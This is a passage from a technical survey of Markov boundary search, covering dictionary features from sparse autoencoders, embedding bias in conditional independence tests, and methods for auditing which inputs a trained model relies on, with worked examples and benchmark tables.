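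With labelled cases from the new clinic, one could find a constant offset and subtract it from the score. Labelled cases would not help if the first meter broke and showed random numbers with the same mean and variance as before. The best prediction from the score would then have an error of 1, however many labelled cases were available. A prediction from diet and the second meter would have an error of 0.5, but nobody can recover those two values from the score.

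Removing the output from the list doesn't solve the problem if the list includes arbitrary directions, because the last hidden layer usually contains a direction that determines the output. Each layer is also a function of the one before it, so features in different layers can substitute for one another and give several boundaries, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns.

Real models are not optimal, so other features usually carry some information about the target that the model failed to use, even once its output is known. A Markov boundary computed from a list of features that includes the output would contain the output and whatever the model overlooked, so it would be of little use for identifying the features behind the model's predictions.

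### Searching for the boundary in a learned space

One response is to learn a better list of variables first and then look for the boundary in it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Markov Blanket Discovery into Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, proposed a method of this kind for images. They assume that an image comes from a set of unobserved variables, called latent variables, and that some of these are the target's parents, children and spouses. The method has three phases:

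1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each image as a few latent variables and reconstructs the image from them. Training also uses the label and the environment.
2. Test each latent variable for dependence on the target given all the others, and keep those that are dependent. Then repeatedly check the result by testing the kept and discarded variables given the kept ones.
3. Train a predictor on the latent variables that remain.

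For a new image, the method searches for the latent values that best reconstruct it and passes the selected ones to the predictor.

The first phase has to avoid the rotation problem. Yin, Wang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how much the environments differ, it recovers the true latent variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. This is sufficient because relabelling or rescaling individual variables does not change which ones are conditionally independent. On real images, they checked how closely the latent variables from different training runs agreed. Close agreement shows that the result is repeatable, but two runs could also agree on the same mixture of the true variables.

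The second phase is weaker than the tests discussed earlier. It trains a predictor on all the latent variables and estimates how much uncertainty each one removes. To simulate not knowing a variable, it substitutes values from other images and averages the predictions. This ignores any dependence between that variable and the others. The estimate is also always zero for a variable the predictor doesn't use, so the procedure comes close to measuring which variables the predictor uses. It treats a variable as independent when the estimate falls below a cutoff. The paper calls this cutoff a significance level, but it does not fix the rate of false rejections. The encoder that supplies the latent values also receives the label, so a variable could appear informative for that reason alone.

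The theory also assumes that the target is independent of the environment given the boundary. This rules out hidden common causes and any environment that directly shifts a child of the target, as with the miscalibrated meter.

The table shows percentage accuracy in new environments. iCaRL is an earlier method that uses the same kind of autoencoder but keeps only the target's parents. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training, but this relationship is reversed in testing. CelebA contains celebrity faces, VLCS combines four photo collections, and PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

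| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Parents only (iCaRL) | Estimated boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.3 | 68.8 | 74.1 |
| CelebA | 60.7 | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| VLCS | 77.2 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| PACS | 83.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 |

The estimated boundary did best on all four, but on VLCS and PACS it beat the parents alone by at most half a percentage point. Most of the improvement on those two seems to come from learning the latent variables, not from choosing among them. The choice mattered more on Colored MNIST, where accuracy was 69.8% when Yin, Wang and colleagues selected only the parents from their own latent variables.

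Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, show why finding the boundary without separating its members may not be enough. They prove that, with enough varied environments, one can learn a representation that contains all the information in the boundary and nothing else, but it may mix the boundary's members in any reversible way. The same classifier still works despite the mixing if only the parents or spouses shift. But if a child or the target's own mechanism shifts, the classifier has to change, and one cannot tell from a mixed representation which part to change.

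Their solution is to learn separate blocks for the parents, children and spouses. Each block may still be mixed internally. The prediction then follows from the product formula introduced earlier:

P(Y = k | image) ∝ P(children | Y = k, spouses) × P(Y = k | parents).

The method uses unlabelled images from the new environment to estimate how both factors have changed. On Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in four visual styles, it beat the best competing method by about one percentage point on average. The proof does not cover this experiment because it requires more than 2n environments for n latent variables. Even four unconnected latent variables would need nine environments, and Office-Home provides three for training.

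Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, do not search for a boundary at all. Their method, SaCRL, learns a representation and at the same time chooses which of three conditions it should satisfy across environments:

- The representation has the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same target value. This suits features that the target causes, such as symptoms of a disease.
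- The target has the same distribution in every environment given the representation, as with an invariant set.
- The representation has the same distribution in every environment overall.

SaCRL uses a kernel measure of dependence to quantify how far the representation violates each condition. It then minimizes the loss in the worst environments plus a penalty that depends mainly on the smallest violation. The loss is necessary because a representation that is the same for every input satisfies the first and third conditions.

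Behnam and Wang argue that a predictive representation can satisfy only the condition that matches the true causal structure. Their claim requires strong assumptions about the environments. In the blood sugar example, diet and the second meter satisfy all three conditions because their joint distribution with blood sugar is the same at both clinics.

One of their experiments does use the Markov boundary, but gives it to SaCRL as an input. They took published causal graphs, supplied the known boundary of a chosen target and simulated several environments. SaCRL picked the right condition in 75% to 95% of runs, depending on the graph. They kept only cases in which the competing condition clearly failed.

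On image benchmarks, SaCRL beat ordinary training by 2.1 percentage points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home. Three details make these gains less impressive:

- Behnam and Wang chose the strength of the penalty by its accuracy in the test environment, which a developer could not do in advance.
- They used a fixed, pretrained image network. When they trained the whole network and tested it on the photos in PACS, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%.
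- On PACS, their own test rejected all three conditions in every split, so the chosen condition was only the closest match.

On Colored MNIST, SaCRL raised accuracy from 27.2% to 45.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, since the task has two classes of roughly equal size, so the model must still have relied on colour to some extent. The earlier boundary method reached 74.1%, but on a different version of the task, as the scores for ordinary training on the two versions show.

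### Dictionary features

Another way to get a list of variables is to look for recognisable concepts in a network that already exists. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's vector of activations x as

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error,

where b is a constant vector and each vᵢ is a direction from a large dictionary. Training keeps most of the coefficients fᵢ at zero for any given input. The hope is that each direction stands for one concept, such as female pronouns, whereas single units usually respond to several unrelated ones. A dictionary that separated X₁ from X₂ in the rotation example would solve the problem there.

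Using dictionary features as the variables would not make the Markov boundary unique, because many combinations of feature values can never occur. One dictionary for GPT-2 small, for example, has 32,768 features, all computed from the same 768 numbers. Dictionaries also reconstruct the activations imperfectly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations. Any information about the target in that error acts like an unrecorded variable. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the stable blanket to graphs with hidden variables but leaves open how to find it from data.

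Marks and colleagues used dictionary features to remove a classifier's reliance on gender. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each dictionary feature affects the classifier's output, and keep those with large effects. This left 67 features.
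2. Have people look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, mostly because of links to gender.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data without those features.

On balanced test data, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% after the third step and 93.1% after the fourth. A classifier trained on balanced data scored 93.0%.

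No test of conditional independence on the training data could have replaced the human judgement. Gender determined profession exactly in those data, so a feature that recorded gender perfectly would by itself be a Markov boundary of the label. People could reject it only because they knew what the classifier was for, and they did so without labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Marks and colleagues also tried removing the 55 features with the largest effect on gender predictions in the balanced data. Average accuracy was the same as with human judgement, but accuracy for the worst-served group was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% with human judgement. Human judgement failed when applied to single units instead of features, because people could not interpret the units.

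SHIFT with retraining resembles the recipe for a stable blanket, which is to remove the features that will shift and then find the best predictor among the rest. In the blood sugar example, setting the first meter to zero in the original model leaves (X₁ + X₃)/3, with an error of 0.667. Retraining changes the weights to give (X₁ + X₃)/2, which lowers the error to 0.5.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces SHIFT's first step with a statistical method that is closer to searching for the Markov boundary. The method, CircuitLasso, uses sparse regression to predict the label from all the dictionary features in one layer, then ranks the features by the size of their coefficients. As in SHIFT, people then pick out the features related to gender. For Pythia-70M, the ranking took 37 seconds, compared with 258 seconds for SHIFT,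 not counting the time people spent on interpretation.

The table gives accuracy on balanced data, then the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. Gemma 2 is a family of larger language models from Google. Concept bottleneck probing is a simpler method that classifies a text only by how closely it matches a set of named concepts.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B |
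|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
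| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

Both methods did about as well as training on balanced data, but in the Gemma models they needed retraining to do so. In the largest model, concept bottleneck probing performed as well as CircuitLasso on the worst-served group, so dictionary features offered little advantage there. The task is also unusually simple, with two professions and one obvious cue.

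### Choosing dictionary features without people

Several later studies automate the choice. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judges with a language model. Scores with and without the model's judgments had a correlation of 0.81, so the judgments made only a modest difference. A common benchmark, spurious correlation removal, needs no judge. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the procedure as training a second classifier to predict the unwanted cue, finding the k dictionary features that contribute most to that prediction, and setting them to zero in the original classifier. A score of 1 means this restores all the accuracy lost to the cue. The procedure requires labels for the cue, so a person has already decided what to remove.

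The score depends on the dictionary as well as the network. *Aligned Training* (2026) changed only how the autoencoder learns and got consistently higher scores on the language model Pythia-160M.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a simpler rule to CLIP, a model that links images and text. It removes every feature whose average activation is higher by some threshold on images with the cue than on images without it, and tunes the threshold on validation data. This comparison does not condition on the target, so it can remove the wrong features. In the earlier example, suppose there are as many cows as camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A feature that equals 1 for cows and 0 for camels averages 0.95 on grass and 0.05 on sand. The rule could remove it as a background feature, although within each species it has no relation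 to the background.

*UNMASK* (2026) does use a significance test, but on surface cues in text instead of dictionary features. For each cue, it takes the training examples that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one associated with it, and tests whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these than on examples without the cue. Only cues that pass are checked further, using altered texts. This screening could not have worked on the biographies, because the training data contained no female professors or male nurses.

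Ranking features by a classifier's weights can also miss features that influence the network. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effect such a classifier implies with the effect of removing a feature. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the implied effect was zero or negligible in 29% to 37% of the cases analysed, even though removal had a noticeable effect. The share was 4% in Llama-3.1-8B. In almost all of these cases, the feature was active only at earlier words, while the classifier read only the last position.

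Classifiers built on dictionary features may also predict poorly after a shift. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained classifiers on ordinary text and tested them on eight datasets with changes such as a different language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Those that used features from a sparse autoencoder often did worse than the baseline logistic regression.

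## Experiments with tests run on text and image embeddings

Hospital records often include doctors' notes and scans as well as numbers, so a search for the Markov boundary has to test whether one feature is still informative given a text or an image. Standard conditional independence tests are unreliable on raw text or pixels, so researchers run them on embeddings instead. Embedding the two variables being tested can only reduce the test's power, but embedding the conditioning variable can make the test reject conditional independence almost every time, even when it holds.

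Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, give the example of testing whether the style of a reply in an online discussion is related to the votes it receives, once the original post is known. A researcher might score each reply for politeness and represent the post with a pretrained encoder, a network that turns text into an embedding.

Suppose the embedding records the post's topic but not the opinion it expresses, and that provocative opinions attract both ruder replies and fewer votes. Among posts with the same embedding, rude replies get fewer votes, even if politeness makes no difference among the replies to any one post. With enough data, any test that can detect this association will reject A ⊥ B | C, even though this independence holds.

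### Which embeddings are safe

Like binning A, reducing a reply to its politeness score can hide a real dependence but cannot create a false one. For example, the test could miss that votes depend on how funny a reply is.

The guarantee against false dependence assumes that the embedding of A was not learned from the values of B in the test data. A network trained to predict the votes on the same replies could memorise them, and its output would then depend on B even if A does not. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (Simnacher, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network is safe to use if it was trained on separate data, or on the test images without B.

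Replacing C with an embedding ψ(C) has the same effect as binning C, because whatever the embedding leaves out can act as a hidden common cause of A and B. Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, give a condition that rules this out. They call an embedding sufficient if it keeps all the information that C carries about either A or B. For example, if it keeps everything about B, then A ⊥ B | C implies

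P(b | a, c) = P(b | c) = P(b | ψ(c)),

so A adds nothing about B once one knows ψ(C).

The embedding needs to be sufficient only for the version of A that the test uses. If the test uses only the reply's politeness, the embedding can lose information in the post about other aspects of the reply. Still, Simnacher and colleagues consider exact sufficiency implausible for learned embeddings, because training captures the relevant information only approximately.

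A sufficient embedding prevents false dependence but can still hide real dependence. In the earlier two-coin example, let A and C be the coins and B the target. C alone carries no information about A or B, so an embedding that discards C entirely is sufficient. The test would then miss that A and C together determine B.

### The size of the false correlation

Thams and Lundborg study a residual correlation test, which is a close relative of GCM with ψ(C) as the conditioning variable. If A ⊥ B | C, Thams and Lundborg prove that the correlation between the true residuals satisfies

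|ρ| = |λ| × √(R²_A × R²_B).

The square root is the geometric mean of two partial R² values. The symbols have these meanings:

- ρ is the correlation between A − E[A | ψ(C)] and B − E[B | ψ(C)].
- R²_A is the share of the variance of A's residual that the original C would explain. It is zero if the embedding predicts A as well as C does. R²_B is the same quantity for B.
- λ is the correlation between the discarded parts, E[A | C] − E[A | ψ(C)] and E[B | C] − E[B | ψ(C)].

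The proof splits each residual into a discarded part, which C could have predicted, and noise, which C could not. If A ⊥ B | C, the noise in A is uncorrelated with the noise in B. Noise is also uncorrelated with every function of C, including the discarded parts. The covariance between the residuals therefore equals the covariance between the discarded parts, and dividing it by the product of the residuals' standard deviations gives the formula.

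In the online discussion, R²_A measures how much better one could predict politeness from the post than from its embedding, and R²_B measures the same for votes. If the embedding omits only how provocative the opinion is, and this affects average politeness and average votes proportionally, λ is 1.

Suppose both R² values are 0.1 and λ is 1, so the false correlation is 0.1. With n cases, the sampling error of a correlation is about 1/√n, so a test at the 5% level rejects when the estimate is more than about 1.96/√n from zero. At about 380 cases, this threshold equals the false correlation, and the test rejects half the time. It falsely rejects about 17% of the time with 100 cases, 89% with 1,000 and over 99% with 2,000. More data makes the problem worse, as it does when regression errors stay the same.

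The false correlation disappears if the embedding predicts either A or B as well as the original does, or if the parts it discards are uncorrelated. For example, the embedding might omit the post's tone, which affects only politeness, and the time of posting, which affects only votes. If tone and time are unrelated, the test remains valid even though the embedding is not sufficient.

Tests that detect more kinds of dependence need embeddings that preserve more information to avoid false positives. Suppose replies to some posts vary widely in both politeness and votes, while replies to others vary less. An embedding that omits this difference may still predict both averages perfectly, so the residuals are uncorrelated. But a large residual for politeness makes a large residual for votes more likely, and a kernel-based test such as KCI can detect this false dependence.

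When A and B really are dependent given C, the discarded information can also hide the dependence. If ρ_C is the residual correlation given the original C, the formula becomes

ρ = √((1 − R²_A)(1 − R²_B)) × ρ_C + λ √(R²_A × R²_B).

If both R² values are 0.1, the real correlation is 0.1 and λ = −0.9, the two terms are 0.09 and −0.09. They cancel, so this test would not detect the dependence with any amount of data.

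### From simulated numbers to Reddit replies

Thams and Lundborg checked their theory in four experiments. In the simplest, C consisted of 20 independent normal variables, A and B were linear functions of C plus independent noise, and the embedding kept only the first five variables. Both R² values were 0.1. The rate of false rejections stayed close to 5% at every sample size when the discarded parts were uncorrelated, but rose to 100% when λ was 1.

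Their next experiment used 15,521 real posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection, with artificial values of A and B. They built these values from two encoders' embeddings so that the smaller, 384-coordinate embedding lacked some of the relevant information. The geometric mean of the R² values was 0.109. With λ = 1 and 2,000 posts, the test falsely rejected the null hypothesis 96% of the time.

With λ = 0, the same embedding should not have caused excess false rejections, but the test falsely rejected 51% of the time with 500 posts and 22% with 1,000. This was due to estimation error, since each regression estimated 384 coefficients from only 400 or 800 posts. From 2,000 posts on, the rate was between 7% and 10%. With ridge regression, the test falsely rejected 73% of the time with 10,000 posts, even when it used the two embeddings combined, which contain all the relevant information.

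In the third experiment, a language model generated the text, so conditional independence given the post held by construction. For each of 3,000 posts, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote a reader's comment in one call and a newsletter summary in another. The calls shared only the post and the model. A was the comment's sentiment score and B was the summary's. Their correlation was 0.516 without adjustment for the post. Conditioning on the two encoders' embeddings reduced it only to 0.215 and 0.232, and the test rejected conditional independence with every embedding tried.

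When Thams and Lundborg used the generating model's own internal states, the remaining correlation was about as large as with the encoders. They averaged the last layer's states over all the words of the prompt and used between 64 and 768 summary coordinates. Averaging may have removed information that the model used when it wrote, or the regressions may have failed to extract information that was there.

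They measured the discarded information directly by running the model again to generate 20 more comments and 20 more summaries for each post. Two comments on the same post are related only through the post, so their covariance equals the variance of E[A | C]. Subtracting the variance the embedding explains gives the size of the discarded part. A similar calculation with one comment and one summary gives λ, which was between 0.64 and 0.72. For every embedding, the formula's predicted correlation was within 0.006 of the average measured value.

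The last experiment used 49,050 replies to 18,743 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. Here C is the comment that each reply answers. Many comments have several replies, so Thams and Lundborg could compare replies to the same comment without any embedding. This gave a correlation of 0.094 between politeness and score. Embeddings of the comment gave estimates between 0.062 and 0.072, so they understated a real dependence. The formula for dependent variables predicts 0.072 for the smaller encoder, the same as the measured value.

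### A test with a declared tolerance

To guard against false correlation, Thams and Lundborg propose a robust test. The researcher sets a tolerance B*, an upper limit on √(R²_A × R²_B). Since |λ| cannot exceed 1, the false correlation cannot exceed B*. The test rejects independence only if the estimated correlation exceeds B* by more than sampling error would explain. With B* = 0, this is the ordinary residual correlation test.

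A researcher can state the tolerance in terms of prediction accuracy. Suppose the researcher believes that predictions of A from the embedding have a mean squared error at most 10% above that of the best predictions from the original text, and likewise for B. Each R² is then at most 1 − 1/1.1, so the tolerance is about 0.091. If the estimated correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, the ordinary test gives a p-value below 10⁻⁸, while the robust test gives an inconclusive p-value of about 0.07.

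Data from single cases cannot confirm that the tolerance is large enough, because that would require knowing how well the best possible predictor could do with the original text. If a richer embedding predicts A and B better, the first embedding discarded something, but if it predicts them no better, some other predictor still might. Testing sufficiency directly does not solve the problem, because sufficiency is itself a conditional independence and the impossibility theorem applies to it.

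Even the lower limit on the tolerance is hard to estimate. In the newsgroup experiment, the larger encoder contained everything the smaller one lacked, so a perfect comparison would have put the limit at 0.109. The median estimate was zero at every sample size because the error from estimating 768 extra coefficients hid the improvement. Comparing with predictions of A and B from a separate sample works better because each prediction adds only one coordinate. Repeated draws with the same C, such as the extra comments from Qwen, can identify the tolerance, but a patient's notes usually come with only one outcome.

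An underestimate can lead to false rejections, and an overestimate can hide real dependences. In the Qwen experiment, using half the true value of √(R²_A × R²_B) gave almost as many false rejections as the ordinary test. The full value gave none, but the test then detected only the strongest dependences that Thams and Lundborg tried. In the experiment with normal variables, a tolerance of 0.1 reduced the power to detect one real dependence from 90% to 4%, even with a sufficient embedding.

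### Summaries of speeches in the German parliament

Simnacher and colleagues used embedded tests to study bias in language models. They tested whether a model's summary (A) of a speech in the German parliament (C) is independent of the speaker's party group or gender (B), given the speech. Dependence would mean that the summary carries information about the speaker that the speech does not.

They first measured false rejections in a simulation with real speeches and summaries but artificial attributes. In one version, they generated a yes-or-no attribute from one encoder's embedding of the speech, then conditioned on the embeddings of three other encoders. The false rejection rate was 6% with 1,000 speeches, 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000. Adding an embedding trained to predict the attribute reduced the rate with 10,000 speeches to 38%. These rates are rough because each comes from 50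 runs.

When Simnacher and colleagues generated the attribute from a different encoder, leaving out that encoder did little harm, and the false rejection rate was at most about 13%. An embedding can therefore be good enough for one attribute and sample size but not for another. They recommend running such a simulation on one's own data before the real test. But the researcher has to choose the artificial attribute, and a real attribute may depend on aspects of the text that no available encoder captures.

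They ran 16 tests on the real attributes, crossing two attributes with two summarising models and four combinations of embeddings. All 16 rejected independence. For gender and summaries by Gemma 4, the test statistic was 24.7 with four pretrained encoders and fell to 4.2 after they added embeddings trained to predict gender. Most of the original association therefore probably came from information that the pretrained encoders did not capture.

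The remaining association is also open to doubt. The test learns a function of the summary that helps to predict gender, then checks whether the residuals of that function and of gender are correlated. This last step uses half the sample, about 25,000 speeches, so a statistic of 4.2 corresponds to a residual correlation of roughly 0.026. By Thams and Lundborg's formula, an insufficient embedding could produce this correlation if both R² values were 0.026 and λ was 1. The simulations with up to 10,000 speeches cannot rule out such a small bias. The same speakers also appear many times, which violates the test's assumption that cases are independent.

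It is also unclear whether the null hypothesis could be false at all. A summary depends only on the speech, the model's weights and random sampling, so Thams and Lundborg point out that A ⊥ B | C must hold for given weights. It can fail only if one treats the weights as random and related to the test cases. Simnacher and colleagues have such a case in mind, in which a model that memorised parliamentary records might reproduce phrasing associated with a particular speaker.

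A nearest-neighbour predictor, which averages the known values of the k most similar training cases, illustrates the effect of memorisation. On new cases, the test held its level. When the test cases were also in the training data, each prediction included the case's own value, and the test rejected more often for smaller k. The rejections for the parliamentary summaries could reflect such memorisation, but an insufficient embedding would also produce them.

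### Tests for images and random objects

The tests in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* avoid the problem because they embed only A and keep the conditioning variables as ordinary columns. In the simulations, A is a brain scan from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and B is an artificial trait. C contains between one and 15 recorded variables, such as age, sex and head size. The theory assumes that the test applied to the embedded scan, B and C is valid, so Simnacher and colleagues compared several candidate tests at sample sizes from 145 to 10,000.

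| Test | False rejections | Power |
|---|---|---|
| RCoT, a fast kernel-based test | Too many up to about 1,100 scans, and slightly too many at some larger sizes | High |
| Wald test in a linear regression | Too many above about 1,475 scans if C has non-linear effects | High |
| CMIknn, Runge's nearest-neighbour test | Close to the nominal level | High with a suitable embedding |
| FCIT, which compares predictions by decision trees | At or below the nominal level | Low |

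Changing the embedding of the scan had little effect on the rate of false rejections but a large effect on power, as the theory predicts. The trait was generated from brain measurements made by one software package. With similar measurements from another package, CMIknn had about as much power as RCoT. With the embedding from an autoencoder trained on other scans, CMIknn's power fell to about the 5% significance level. CMIknn was also too slow for more than about 1,100 scans.

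*Conditional Independence Testing for Random Objects via Generative Models* (Zhang, Yang and Shao, 2026) allows C to be a complex object, such as a probability distribution or a network. The method requires a distance between objects that satisfies certain conditions. It represents each object by a point, so that the squared distance between two points equals the distance between their objects. Different objects get different points, so conditional independence holds for the full embedding exactly when it holds for the objects.

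The full embedding usually has infinitely many coordinates, and the test keeps only the leading ones. The test's guarantee assumes that the discarded coordinates of C carry very little information about A and B. The rest of the method follows the authors' earlier test for vectors, with one neural network generating A from C and another generating B from C.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which A, B and C were normal distributions and the mean of C had between one and ten dimensions. With 2,000 observations, their test falsely rejected 5.2% to 7.0% of the time. At ten dimensions, two competing methods did so 41% to 46% of the time, even with their most favourable settings. When C was instead a vector of 100 numbers, used without any embedding, the test by Zhang and colleagues falsely rejected 7.5% to 7.8% of the time, while both competitors did so in every run. With 4,000 observations,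 the test's rate fell to about 6%.

When C was one-dimensional, the new test was less powerful than one competitor, detecting a moderate dependence 39% to 42% of the time, compared with 62% to 66%. In all these simulations, A and B depended on C only through a single weighted sum, a simple structure that neural networks can exploit.

This approach avoids the problem only if the distance preserves the relevant information. A suitable distance exists for normal distributions. For doctors' notes, the obvious choice would be a distance between pretrained embeddings, but this is zero for any two notes that the encoder maps to the same embedding, so the test could not use information the encoder had discarded.

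### Effects on the search for a boundary

None of these studies searches for a Markov boundary, but algorithms such as Grow-Shrink and IAMB would make the same errors whenever the conditioning set contained a text or an image. A false rejection adds a redundant feature to the boundary in the growing phase and keeps it there in the shrinking phase.

In the opening example, an aspirin prescription is a sign of smoking. Suppose we ignore chest pain, and the only thing that matters in the first hospital's notes is whether each patient smokes. Aspirin is then redundant for predicting lung cancer given the notes. If the embedding of the notes loses smoking status completely, aspirin and lung cancer have a false correlation of 0.15. If the embedding instead classifies 90% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers correctly, R² is 0.27 for aspirin and 0.02 for lung cancer, λ is 1, and the false correlation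 is still 0.07. With 5,000 patients, a 5% test would almost always add aspirin to the boundary.

As with binning, including aspirin in the boundary is a mistake only if the model will receive the full notes. If it will receive only the embedding, aspirin belongs to the boundary of the available features, although it is still a shortcut that depends on the prescribing policy. The shortcut would become less useful with a better embedding of the notes, but not with a better independence test.

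Invariant causal prediction would have a related problem. Suppose the risk of lung cancer given the full notes is the same at every hospital, but some hospitals have more smokers and the encoder leaves out smoking status. Among patients with the same embedding, the risk is then higher at the hospitals with more smokers, so a test run on the embeddings would wrongly reject the notes as an invariant predictor. The method's guarantee could fail as a result, because it depends on the true causes passing this test.

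Missed dependences, by contrast, remove real members from the boundary. This can happen when an encoder for chest X-rays discards small tumours, or when the bias from embedding the notes cancels a real correlation. Omitting a member usually harms predictions more than including a redundant feature does, at least without a shift, as the simulations with known graphs showed.

The robust test admits fewer shortcuts but misses more members of the Markov boundary. For the Qwen texts, the tolerance must be at least 0.30 to cover the worst case. In the infection example, the partial correlation between allergy and infection, given fever and coughing, is −0.29, so a robust test with a tolerance of 0.30 would leave out allergy no matter how many patients the hospital had.

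## Testing which features a trained model uses

A target's Markov boundary depends on the data, not on the model trained on them. But a model's prediction is also a variable, so it has its own Markov boundary, the smallest set of inputs that makes the other inputs redundant for determining that prediction. An auditor can compare the two boundaries to see whether the model relies on the features that carry information about the target.

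In the infection example, one wrong test led IAMB to select only fever (F) and days off work (W). The best model with those features predicts (3F + 2W)/17.

| Feature | In the boundary of infection severity | In the boundary of the prediction | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Yes | Yes | The model uses an informative feature |
| Coughing | Yes | No | The model misses information |
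| Allergy | Yes | No | The model misses information |
| Days off work | No | Yes | The model relies on a proxy |

Even a perfect match between the boundaries would not prove a model safe, because the target's own boundary can contain a child that shifts.

If every combination of input values is possible, the prediction's Markov boundary consists of exactly the inputs that can change the model's output. When all the other inputs are fixed, the prediction depends only on the remaining one, so the two are independent only if changing that input never changes the prediction.

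### Duplicated inputs

This equivalence fails when inputs duplicate each other. Suppose the table again has a second fever column, F′, identical to F in training, and the model predicts

(F′ + C − A)/4,

where C is coughing and A is allergy. The model reads F′ and not F. But anyone who knows F also knows F′, so the prediction is independent of F′ given F, C and A. Even a perfect test with unlimited data would find no reliance on F′.

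Suppose that F′ reads 4 too high at a new hospital while F stays correct. This raises every prediction by 1, and the expected squared error rises from 0.5 to 1.5. A model that used F would be unaffected, but the two models make identical predictions in training. The prediction, like the target, has two Markov boundaries, and the training data cannot show which one matches the model's inputs.

An auditor with access to the model can determine which features it uses by changing an input directly. Adding 1 to F′ raises the prediction by 0.25, while adding 1 to F has no effect.

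Changing a feature's values at random means running the model on records that may never occur, such as a patient with a high fever in one column and none in the other. A decision tree might contain a rule that applies only to five-year-olds who have smoked for 20 years. Changing ages at random would trigger the rule and suggest that the model relies on age in a way that affects no real patient.

Some features are also hard to change on their own. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler give the example of a skin lesion's symmetry. A lesion can be made less symmetric in infinitely many ways, and doing so also changes its area, colour and border length.

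*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) replaces each pixel with values that fit the surrounding patch, which keeps the altered images more realistic. A pixel then counts as relevant only if it affects the prediction and is hard to predict from its neighbours, so pixels that duplicate their neighbours get little weight even if the model uses them.

### The conditional randomisation test

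The conditional randomisation test applies the same idea to any feature, under the model-X assumption that the feature's distribution given the others is known. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, describe the general procedure, which works as follows for a model's predictions:

1. Measure the association between the feature and the predictions, for example by their correlation.
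2. Draw a new value of the feature for each case from its distribution given the other features. Leave those features and the original predictions unchanged, and measure the association again.
3. Repeat step 2 K times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of artificial associations at least as large as the real one)/(K + 1).

A test at the 5% level needs K to be at least 19, since p can never be smaller than 1/(K + 1).

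For days off work, the new values come from a normal distribution with mean F + C and variance 2. The real column correlates at 0.94 with the predictions of (3F + 2W)/17, while the artificial columns correlate at about 0.83. With a few hundred patients, the test would easily detect that the model uses days off work.

Duplicate features are still a problem for this test. If F′ is a copy of F, its only realistic value given F is F itself, so every artificial column equals the real one and p is 1.

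An auditor usually has to estimate the feature's distribution. The auditor can run the model on as many unlabelled cases as needed, but a larger test sample also makes the test more sensitive to errors in that estimate.

Regression-based tests such as GCM have a similar problem. If the model does not use a feature, the other inputs determine the model's prediction, so the prediction's residual is only regression error. Reducing that error does not help, because GCM divides by the size of the residuals. Suppose the regression for the feature has a typical error of 0.1 times the feature's residual standard deviation, and the two regressions make the same mistakes. With 1,000 cases, GCM then falsely rejects almost 90% of the time, compared with about 6% in the earlier example with a noisy target.

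*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) uses TabPFN both to estimate the feature's distribution and to predict the target. After each draw from that distribution, it measures how much probability the model gives to the target's true values. This tests whether the feature carries information about the target, not whether the model uses it. Days off work add nothing once fever, coughing and allergy are known, so redrawing them would not make predictions of infection worse on average. The test would not reject the null hypothesis, even though the model in the example relies on days off.

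### Shapley values

Many developers explain individual predictions with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. To calculate them, one keeps some of the case's features at their actual values and draws the rest from their distribution given those. The contribution of feature j to a set C is the average change in the output when j joins the features kept fixed:

γ = E[f(C and j fixed)] − E[f(C fixed)].

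The Shapley value φ is a weighted average of these contributions over all sets C of other features.
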